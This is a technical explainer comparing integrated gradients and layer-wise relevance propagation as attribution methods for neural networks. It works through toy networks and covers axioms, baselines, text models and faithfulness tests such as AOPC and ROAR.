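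Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for any continuous function that has a gradient almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) showed that this condition is too weak. The standard counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions whose steepness is limited, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks have such a limit on their steepness.

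That proviso fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has no gradient where x₁ = x₂. The attributions jump from one side of that line to the other. At (1.01, 1), x₁ is the larger feature all the way from the baseline and gets the whole 1.01, while at (1, 1.01), x₂ gets all of it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast IG changes as the input changes.

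### Network A, exactly and by summation

Network A outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to (3, 1), the input is (3α, α), and the output neuron's sum is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1. The sum is negative for the first half of the path, so the output ReLU is off and both gradients are 0. For the second half, the ReLU is on and the gradients are 1 and −1. Their averages over the whole path are 0.5 and −0.5.

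- x₁ gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- x₂ gets 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

The total is 1, as completeness requires. Gradient × input gave 3 and −1 because it applied the slopes of the second half to the entire path.

In a real network, the integral has no convenient formula, so software replaces it with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

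With five steps, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Network A's output ReLU is on at three of them, so the average gradients are 0.6 and −0.6, and the attributions are 1.8 and −0.6. They add up to 1.2, although the output rose by only 1. Completeness requires these two numbers to be equal, so the mismatch reveals the error even if the correct attributions are unknown. With 21 steps, the total falls to about 1.05.

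The check can understate the error, because errors in different features can offset each other. With five steps, the attribution to x₁ is 0.3 too high and the attribution to x₂ is 0.1 too low, so the total is off by only 0.2.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. They recommend checking the total each time and adding steps if the error is too large. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used 500 steps for an image classifier and suggest judging the discrepancy against the size of the output. Each step requires another gradient, so IG takes far more computation than LRP.

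### The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG mainly by argument, because every empirical test they could think of left it unclear whether an odd result came from the attribution method, the network or the test's artificial inputs. They instead listed axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. There are five axioms besides completeness.

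- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. In IG, every unchanged feature gets zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so completeness assigns the whole difference to the one that changed.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. IG satisfies this because the gradients depend only on the function the network computes. LRP does not satisfy it.
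- **Linearity.** If an output is a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Economists had already studied how to divide the total cost of a shared service among participants who demand different amounts of it. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 method is the same as IG with a baseline of zero, where the inputs are the participants' demands and f gives the total cost. The method raises all demands from zero in proportion and charges each participant the average marginal cost of their demand along the way, multiplied by the amount they demanded.

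A rival method, due to Shapley and Shubik, switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. It gives each feature its Shapley value, the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. For network A, averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 and −0.5, the same as IG, but the two methods can differ. Consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so IG gives it 1 and gives x₂ 0. Under Shapley-Shubik, the output rises only when the second feature in the order is switched, so each feature gets 0.5 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is "somewhat subjective". They also object to Shapley-Shubik on practical grounds, because a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features and following even one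 order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Integrating the gradients along any route from the baseline to the input other than the straight line gives another attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues call all of these methods, including IG, path methods. Two of their claims about path methods do not hold as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and the second is that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They allowed that averages over several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, satisfy the axioms too.

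They supported the claim about path methods with a theorem on cost sharing that Friedman proved in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neural networks don't behave like this. In network A, for example, raising x₂ lowers the output. Friedman's theorem also covers only routes on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such routes. Once negative attributions are allowed, methods that use other routes also satisfy the four axioms.

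If a path doubles back, a feature can get a negative attribution even when raising it never lowers the output. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first goes around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square, and changing it affects the output only while x₂ is above zero. On this path, x₁ changes under that condition only along the top edge, where it falls from 1 to 0. It therefore gets −1, and x₂ gets 2, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. Averaging over paths on which neither feature ever decreases could not give x₁ a negative attribution.

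Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. For functions with continuous gradients, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over one-way routes, which include both IG and Shapley-Shubik. The result also holds for ReLU networks wherever the gradients exist along almost all of the relevant routes.

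Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies to two features only if they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. In that case, the route must keep their values equal along the way. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, whereas the straight line gives 1/2 to each. But when the values differ, as they do at (3, 1), the axiom doesn't determine the route. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that uses a straight line when the values match and a curve in other cases. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it.

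*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a curved path, adapted to the network, to reduce the noise that builds up along a straight line. It also includes a proof of symmetry. But because the path depends on the network, the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either one, so linearity is no longer guaranteed.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that each of four sets of conditions uniquely identifies integrated gradients.

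| Methods under consideration | Conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Path methods with a one-way route | Symmetry, scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A fixed division for products of powers, continuity |

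Scale invariance means that attributions don't depend on units, so converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves them unchanged. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline value, the features can be rescaled so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Every feature then goes from zero to one, so symmetry requires the route to be straight, and it stays straight when the features are converted back to their original units.

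Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature gets a share of the output in proportion to its value. This is reasonable for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously reasonable for a neural network.

Symmetric monotonicity concerns attribution per unit of change. If one function never responds more strongly to feature i than another function responds to feature j, then i must not get more per unit than j. (For ReLU networks, they use a version of this condition that does not rely on derivatives.)

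The last row of the table is based on how IG treats simple products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a baseline of zero, IG divides the product's value in proportion to how many times each input appears as a factor, so x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101. Shapley-Shubik gives each input half. The continuity condition extends IG's division to any function that a series of such products can approximate.

IG is therefore unique only for someone who wants one of these sets of conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, because researchers have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. Their theorems also take the baseline as given, and the choice of baseline can change the attributions more than the choice of path.

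### What the baseline changes

The table below shows network A at the same input, (3, 1), with three different baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

On the path from (2, 0), both features rise by 1. The output neuron's sum stays at 1, so its ReLU stays on and the gradients remain 1 and −1. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, which add up to 0 because the output is 1 at both ends. All three rows are correct. The first row explains why the output is 1 instead of 0, and the second explains why it did not change when both features rose.

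Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. That excludes (2, 0) and (3, 0), but a near-zero output isn't sufficient. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would contain traces of the altered photograph. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal. For images, they suggest black, which may show edges more cleanly, but they note that random noise also contains no objects.

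With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no attribution, however much the network relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. x₁ got no attribution in the last row of the table for the same reason. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the attribution for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no attribution to pixels of that colour.

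Outside images, zero may not mean that a feature is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be at extreme risk, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would give that reading no attribution.

They go through several alternatives for images, and each has a drawback.

- **Maximum distance.** This baseline sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual one. No pixel can match its baseline, but the result is close to a negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about it.
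- **Blurred.** A blurred copy looks to a person like an image with information missing. It favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred and so gets little attribution.
- **Random.** The pixels can be uniform noise, or the original image plus Gaussian noise. Some pixels will land near their actual values by chance, and the attribution will miss them.
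- **Averaged.** One can compute IG from many baselines and average the results, so that a pixel overlooked with one baseline gets credit with another.

For network A, averaging the results for the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) gives 1.25 and −0.75. Completeness now applies to the average baseline output, so the attributions sum to 1 minus the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5. Expected gradients, a version by Erion and colleagues, draws the baselines from the training images, so the attribution explains how an image's score differs from that of a typical image. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it needs more samples than ordinary IG for the total to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), which proposes a competing method, argues that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

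Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline. Each baseline depends on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and nothing in the network determines which assumption is right.

### Baselines and paths for text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. IG treats each number as a feature and adds up their attributions to get one score per token. But most points between the embedding of "good" and that of a baseline token do not correspond to any word. The model has never been given such inputs, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes text. The problem is milder for images, where the points between a photograph and a black baseline are darker versions of the same photograph.

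*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) keeps the path close to real words. The method starts from the input word, finds a neighbouring word in the vocabulary, and adjusts that neighbour's embedding so that each coordinate lies between those of the previous point and the baseline. It uses the adjusted point as a step on the path and repeats the search from the neighbouring word. Completeness still holds because this is another path method.

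They compared it with IG on three language models and three sets of reviews. Their tests included deleting the top-scoring fifth of the words, to see how far the prediction fell, and keeping only those words. They report better results than IG in eight of the nine combinations, although some margins were small. The exception was the model RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews. The new path was again closer to real words (an average distance of 0.48, against 0.71 for IG), but IG did better on the tests, so staying near real words does not guarantee a better attribution.

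The baseline for text is also in dispute. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. They admit that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding represents a word with no importance. Other options include the average embedding and the special tokens for padding, unknown words or masked words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) distinguishes eight versions of IG, which differ in the baseline (zero or mask), the number of steps (100 or 1,000) and whether they explain a raw score or a probability.

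*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using padding as the baseline because its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suspects that training has changed the padding embedding. It measured the model's output on inputs made up only of baseline tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, so the mask was much closer to neutral. With a single token, the output was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so neither was neutral.

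The mask token can serve as the baseline only for models that learned to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it for a diffusion language model, which is trained to predict masked tokens at every position and so has a learned representation of missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, have no equivalent. Even the diffusion model is trained only on the two ends of the path, the mask and the actual token, and not on the mixtures in between.

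### Applying IG inside a network

The standard formula relates the input directly to the output, without separating out the hidden layers. The chain rule can split each gradient into the parts that pass through each neuron of a hidden layer. Adding up one neuron's parts over all the features and along the whole path gives that neuron's attribution, called its conductance. In network A with a baseline of (0, 0), the two hidden neurons have conductances of 1.5 and −0.5.

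Lundstrom and colleagues adapted this to find the neurons behind one region of an image. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they ranked one layer's neurons by their contribution from a box around the right-hand light, then switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. Switching off the top 1% ranked by ordinary conductance instead lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions. The first ranking seems to have found neurons tied to the right-hand light, though this is a single photograph.

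*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG within each layer of a transformer. The method, layer-wise integrated gradients, estimates how much each token's representation entering a layer contributes to each token's representation leaving it. It treats the layer as two blocks, attention and the small feed-forward network that follows. Within attention, it handles each of the parallel calculations, called heads, separately.

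IG requires a single number as output, but these blocks output lists of numbers. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use the straight-line distance between a block's output and its value at the baseline. By completeness, the contributions add up to that distance, and dividing them by it makes them add up to 1. To combine the blocks, they multiply a token's contribution to a head by that head's contribution to the layer's output, then sum over the heads. The combined contributions also add up to 1, much as relevance stays constant from layer to layer in LRP. Unlike LRP, the method needs no rule for the softmax or for normalisation. Because distance has no direction, a contribution shows that a token moved the output but not what it moved the output towards.

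The combined contributions can differ from IG's result for the whole layer, so Suzuki and colleagues measured the difference on 1,700 sentences using BERT-base, a 12-layer model from 2018. The choice of baseline for the attention block affected the difference most. Switching the feed-forward block's baseline between all zeros and the attention block's output at its own baseline changed the average difference by at most about 0.001.

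When they used the target token's embedding as the baseline for every token in both calculations, the average difference was 0.214. With zero baselines throughout, it was 0.777, but they warn against comparing these two figures because the reference attribution also changes. Like the black image, the target-token baseline gives zero attribution to any input that matches it. This includes the target token itself, so they have to estimate its contribution to itself separately.

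They also plotted the contributions for one sentence from a financial report. In the lowest layer, the contributions to each token came mostly from the token itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the distant phrase "a decline of 19%" contributed increasingly to "The firm's drop in net", and from layer 9 onwards the contributions spread more evenly over the sentence. Suzuki and colleagues present this as a qualitative reading of one example. Their measurements on the 1,700 sentences compare one IG calculation with another, so they test whether the method is consistent, not whether the contributions match what drives the model's output.

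## When do the two methods agree, and why do they differ?

At the input (3, 1), IG with a baseline of (0, 0) and the basic LRP rule with the bias left out both assign 1.5 and −0.5 to the features of network A. This match is a coincidence of how network A is built. In ReLU networks without biases, however, IG with a zero baseline and the basic rule always give the same attributions.

### The proof for networks without biases

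Multiply the input by a positive number α. With no bias to add, every sum in the first layer is also multiplied by α. ReLU(αz) equals α · ReLU(z), so the activations grow by the same factor, and so does everything in the layers above. Therefore

f(αx) = α · f(x)

None of the sums changes sign, so every ReLU stays as it was. The line from zero to the input (apart from zero itself) lies in a single linear region, and the gradient is the same everywhere on it. The average gradient that IG uses is then just the gradient at the input:

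IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × input. The basic LRP rule reaches the same result one layer at a time. The claim to prove is that every neuron k has relevance aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. It is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value and whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true of every neuron in some layer. If neuron k is on, its activation aₖ equals its sum zₖ, so the two cancel in the message to neuron i:

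Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aᵢ · wᵢₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ

A neuron that is off passes back neither relevance nor gradient, so adding up the messages from the neurons k that are on gives aᵢ · Σₖ wᵢₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. By the chain rule, this equals aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ, so the claim also holds one layer down. Repeating this step down to the input gives each feature a relevance of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Without its bias, network A becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)). Its output at (3, 1) is 2, and all three methods assign 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂.

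The IG half of the proof comes from *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021). The paper also covers functions that grow with a higher power of α, for which IG equals gradient × input divided by that power. For example, the product x₁x₂ grows with α², so IG gives each factor half the product. AttnLRP divides products in the same way.

Hesse and colleagues tested how much biases matter in practice by training three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

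| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with / without biases | Average difference between gradient × input and IG, with / without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% / 78.54% | 79.0% / 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% / 90.25% | 97.8% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% / 91.12% | 93.8% / 0.0% |

Without biases, the two methods differ only slightly, because IG's integral is approximated with a sum. They give very different attributions when the network has biases. In a network without biases, a single gradient can also replace the 128 or so that IG needed to converge. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly in these networks, all of which are old, but Hesse and colleagues don't guarantee the same for every network, because a network without biases must output zero for an all-zero input.

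### The comparison by Ancona and colleagues

The LRP half of the proof also holds for networks with biases, provided that the sum zₖ includes the bias and the bias is assigned its share of the relevance. This version of the basic rule is therefore the same as gradient × input in any ReLU network. Only the step from gradient × input to IG requires the biases to be zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result in 2017. If ε is negligible and biases are assigned their share of the relevance, the epsilon rule gives each feature a relevance equal to its value times a modified gradient. This gradient is calculated with the usual chain rule, except that the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function f at z. For ReLU, the ratio is the same as the slope: 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

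For other activation functions, the ratio f(z)/z and the slope at z differ. Tanh, an S-shaped function, is 0 at z = 0, so f(z)/z is its average slope between 0 and z. LRP therefore uses an average slope at each neuron, much as IG uses an average gradient for the whole network. The sigmoid function is 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. A neuron whose sum is near zero can therefore dominate the attribution, and Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results with sigmoids.

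*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the competing method DeepLIFT, relied on this equivalence to use gradient × input in place of LRP in its experiments, because the researchers knew of no LRP software that ran on graphics processors. The comparison therefore tests LRP's basic rule, but not the alpha-beta rule or the later gamma rule.

Ancona and colleagues also proved that gradient × input, IG with a zero baseline, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and setting one feature at a time to zero all give the same attributions in a linear model. To test how far real networks depart from this, they took random sets of features and compared the sum of each set's attributions with the change in the output when the whole set is set to zero. None of these methods can match that change for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly, because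 one number per feature can't represent interactions. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same attributions and the sums matched the output changes almost perfectly, so each word seems to have contributed independently of the others.

Agreement between IG and LRP alone is weaker evidence. The bias-free version of network A isn't linear, yet both methods give x₁ a contribution of 3, although setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 2.

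### What breaks the agreement

A bias does not grow with the input, so a neuron's sum can change sign along the path from zero to the input. In network A, the output neuron switches on halfway along the path, so the path crosses more than one linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates IG exactly by finding the points where the path enters a new region and weighting the gradient in each region by the length of the path inside it. Gradient × input, and therefore the basic rule, uses only the gradient in the region that contains the input.

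If LRP's denominator omits the bias, the two methods disagree even for a linear model. For f(x) = 2 + 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (2, 1), IG with a zero baseline gives 6 and −4. LRP divides the whole output of 4 in the ratio 6 to −4, which gives 12 and −8.

Other propagation rules and baselines lead to different attributions even without biases, as in the bias-free version of network A at (3, 1).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
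|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, basic LRP rule, IG from (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP, gamma rule (γ = 1) | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP, alpha 1, beta 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| IG from (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The LRP rows have the same sum because most of the rules exactly conserve relevance when there are no biases (*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, 2022). IG from (0, 0) also has this sum because the output there is zero. The gamma rule connects two of the rows. It is equivalent to the epsilon rule at γ = 0 and approaches alpha 1, beta 0 as γ grows (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, 2022), so γ controls how far LRP moves from gradient × input.

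Ancona and colleagues remark that LRP can be read as having a built-in zero baseline. It therefore shares a weakness of IG with a black baseline. Under LRP's basic rule, an input feature with a value of zero contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance, so black pixels are missing from both heatmaps.

### Two networks that compute the same function

To show that LRP violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same attributions, Sundararajan and colleagues compared network A with a second network, called network B from here on:

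g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where the bias of −1 is added. Network A adds it at the output neuron, and network B adds it at the hidden neuron that receives x₁. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the two networks have the same output. If x₁ is below 1, the output neuron's sum is negative in network A and at most zero in network B, so both networks output 0.

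At (3, 1), network B's hidden activations are 2 and 1, and its output is 2 − 1 = 1. The methods give these attributions:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Basic LRP rule, bias left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Basic LRP rule, bias takes its share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In the middle row, the features' attributions include the bias. Network A's bias is at the output neuron, which receives contributions from both features, so it changes both attributions. Network B's bias is at a neuron that only x₁ feeds, so all of it goes to x₁, whose attribution drops from 3 to 2, while x₂'s stays at −1.

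When the biases take their share, the difference disappears. This is true of any two ReLU networks that compute the same function, because this version of the rule equals gradient × input and the gradient depends only on the function. (The gradient has to exist at the input, and ε must be negligible.)

The rule also has the main fault of gradient × input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the hidden neuron is off, so all the relevance goes to the output neuron's bias and none to x. A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, lists LRP as satisfying sensitivity and violating implementation invariance, but in ReLU networks this version of the basic rule violates sensitivity and satisfies implementation invariance.

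The consequences can be much larger than in network B. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a grid and connected each classification score to only one of them. They then inserted a layer with two additional neurons. One adds up the activations from the three disconnected photographs, and the other computes the same total with a minus sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs don't change. But the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so it sends relevance to the first neuron with nothing from the second to offset it. In VGG19, almost all the relevance moved to photographs that could not affect the score.

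Suppose the connected photograph contributes 1 to a neuron and the extra neurons contribute 99 and −99. The z⁺ rule gives the disconnected photographs 99% of the relevance. The basic rule sends them 99 and −99 times the neuron's relevance, and these amounts cancel when they reach the same pixels.

### Should an explanation depend on the implementation?

Sundararajan and colleagues think attributions should not depend on how a network implements its function. They argue that attributing an output means assigning credit for it to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't involve the network's internal layout. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on where it starts, and they consider it undesirable for the attributions to vary with the starting point.

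They trace LRP's failure to the chain rule. Gradients multiply correctly through any series of intermediate steps, but LRP works with ratios of larger changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. (In a single chain of numbers, such ratios do multiply correctly, because the middle terms cancel. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs and a rule must divide relevance among them.)

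Pahde and colleagues, three of whom helped introduce LRP, accept that invariance is desirable if one regards the network as a function. But they write that LRP explains a prediction as messages passing through the network, and that the network's structure affects those messages "by design".

LRP's attributions can depend on how a network is written, even when its outputs do not. For example, many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift activations by fixed amounts once training is over. Merging such a layer into the linear layer next to it leaves every output unchanged but may change LRP's attributions. Pahde and colleagues treat some of this dependence as a defect and remove it by converting the network to a standard form before applying LRP, a step they call canonization. This generally improved the explanations in the architectures they tested, though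 the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured.

For one architecture, DenseNet, the conversion also has to move a shift past a ReLU. Applying the same step to network B rewrites ReLU(x₁ − 1) as max(x₁, 1) − 1 and moves the bias of −1 to the output neuron. With the bias left out, LRP then gives 1.5 and −0.5, as it does for network A. But this agreement depends on choosing the form with the bias at the output as the standard one, and the function alone gives no reason to prefer it.

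The dependence is a fault if the attribution is meant to describe how much of the output is due to each feature, since networks A and B should then get the same answer, but an account of the calculation inside the network may reasonably differ between them. The attributions in the example by Rao and colleagues are hard to defend on either view, because the disconnected photographs cannot change the score, even though they pass through the extra neurons.

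### The noise argument for LRP's rules

LRP's developers also depart from the gradient for a practical reason: it is noisy in deep networks. The basic LRP rule is similar to gradient × input, as *ECQx* (2021) points out, so it inherits this noise. A sufficiently large ε suppresses some of the noise, and the alpha-beta rule reduces it further. The best alpha and beta values vary with the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that alpha 2, beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while alpha 1, beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

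*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measured how stable attributions are by adding slight random noise to images and correlating the attributions before and after. In a network modified to make its explanations more stable, the average correlation was 0.98 for LRP, 0.82 for IG and 0.76 for gradient × input.

Stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that an attribution is correct. Guided backpropagation, a method that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU, scored 0.94 in the same test. Yet Sundararajan and colleagues show that in network A it gives x₂ an attribution of zero for every input, although raising x₂ can lower the output. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that guided backpropagation essentially reconstructs part of the input, and that this reconstruction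 has little to do with the network's decision. Such an attribution can be stable because the image has hardly changed.

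## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful to the network?

An attribution is faithful if it matches what drives the network's output. Nobody has the correct attribution for a trained network, so we can't test faithfulness by comparing against it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered would not need to estimate their importance.

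Even though we know every weight in network A, there are several defensible ways to divide its output at (3, 1) among the inputs. Researchers therefore test whether an attribution has the properties a faithful one should have. For example, removing the features with the highest scores should change the output more than removing others, and changing the network should usually change the attribution.

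### Why a plausible heatmap proves little

People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, but this is an unreliable test of whether it is faithful to the network. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8. The blank pixels in the gaps on the left side of the digit explain that choice. A heatmap that highlights the background can also be correct if the network uses the background.

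An odd heatmap is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from a bad attribution method or from a network that uses odd evidence. Without a correct attribution to compare it with, a reader can easily blame the network for the method's error.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Looking right is therefore not evidence that a heatmap is faithful, because one that traces an object's outline will look right whatever the network computes.

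### Deletion tests

Samek and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human judgement.

1. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by their relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant region with random values and record the new score for the predicted class.
3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier damage in place. Stop after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the drop in the score over all the steps and all the images.

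With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements, L for the number of replacements and ⟨ ⟩ for the average over images, the result is

AOPC = ⟨ Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ⟩ / (L + 1), for k = 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the ranking puts the important regions first, the score falls early and the area is large.

Network A at (3, 1) has only two features to delete. If we set x₁ to zero first and then x₂, the output goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, so the AOPC is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. In the opposite order, the output goes from 1 to 2 and then to 0, so the AOPC is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. Attributions that rank x₁ above x₂ therefore score higher. All five LRP rules in the earlier table and IG with each of the three baselines rank the features this way, so they all score 0.67. Their scores are the same because the test uses only the order of the features, not the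 amounts attributed to them.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP had the largest areas on all three. Deconvolution, an older method that sends signals backwards through the network's filters, came second. Ranking pixels by gradient size came last, and did worse than a random order on one collection. These were fairly weak baselines, since a gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and the comparison could not include IG, which did not exist yet.

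Many later tests, including the one Lee and Millan Arias used for DynamicLRP, add a second run that deletes the least relevant features first, and report the area between the two curves.

### The objection to damaged inputs, and retraining

An image with a hundred patches replaced by random noise is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall even if the original patches contained no evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of implausible explanations.

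Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, so most of the first network's fall in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar to it.

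ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", retrains the network every time pixels are removed. It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains five new networks on the result and measures their accuracy. A good attribution should make accuracy fall quickly. The ROAR experiments tested plain gradients, guided backpropagation and IG with a black baseline and 25 steps, on three large image collections. None of these methods reliably did better than a random ranking. Averaging the squared attributions from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better. The experiments did not include LRP.

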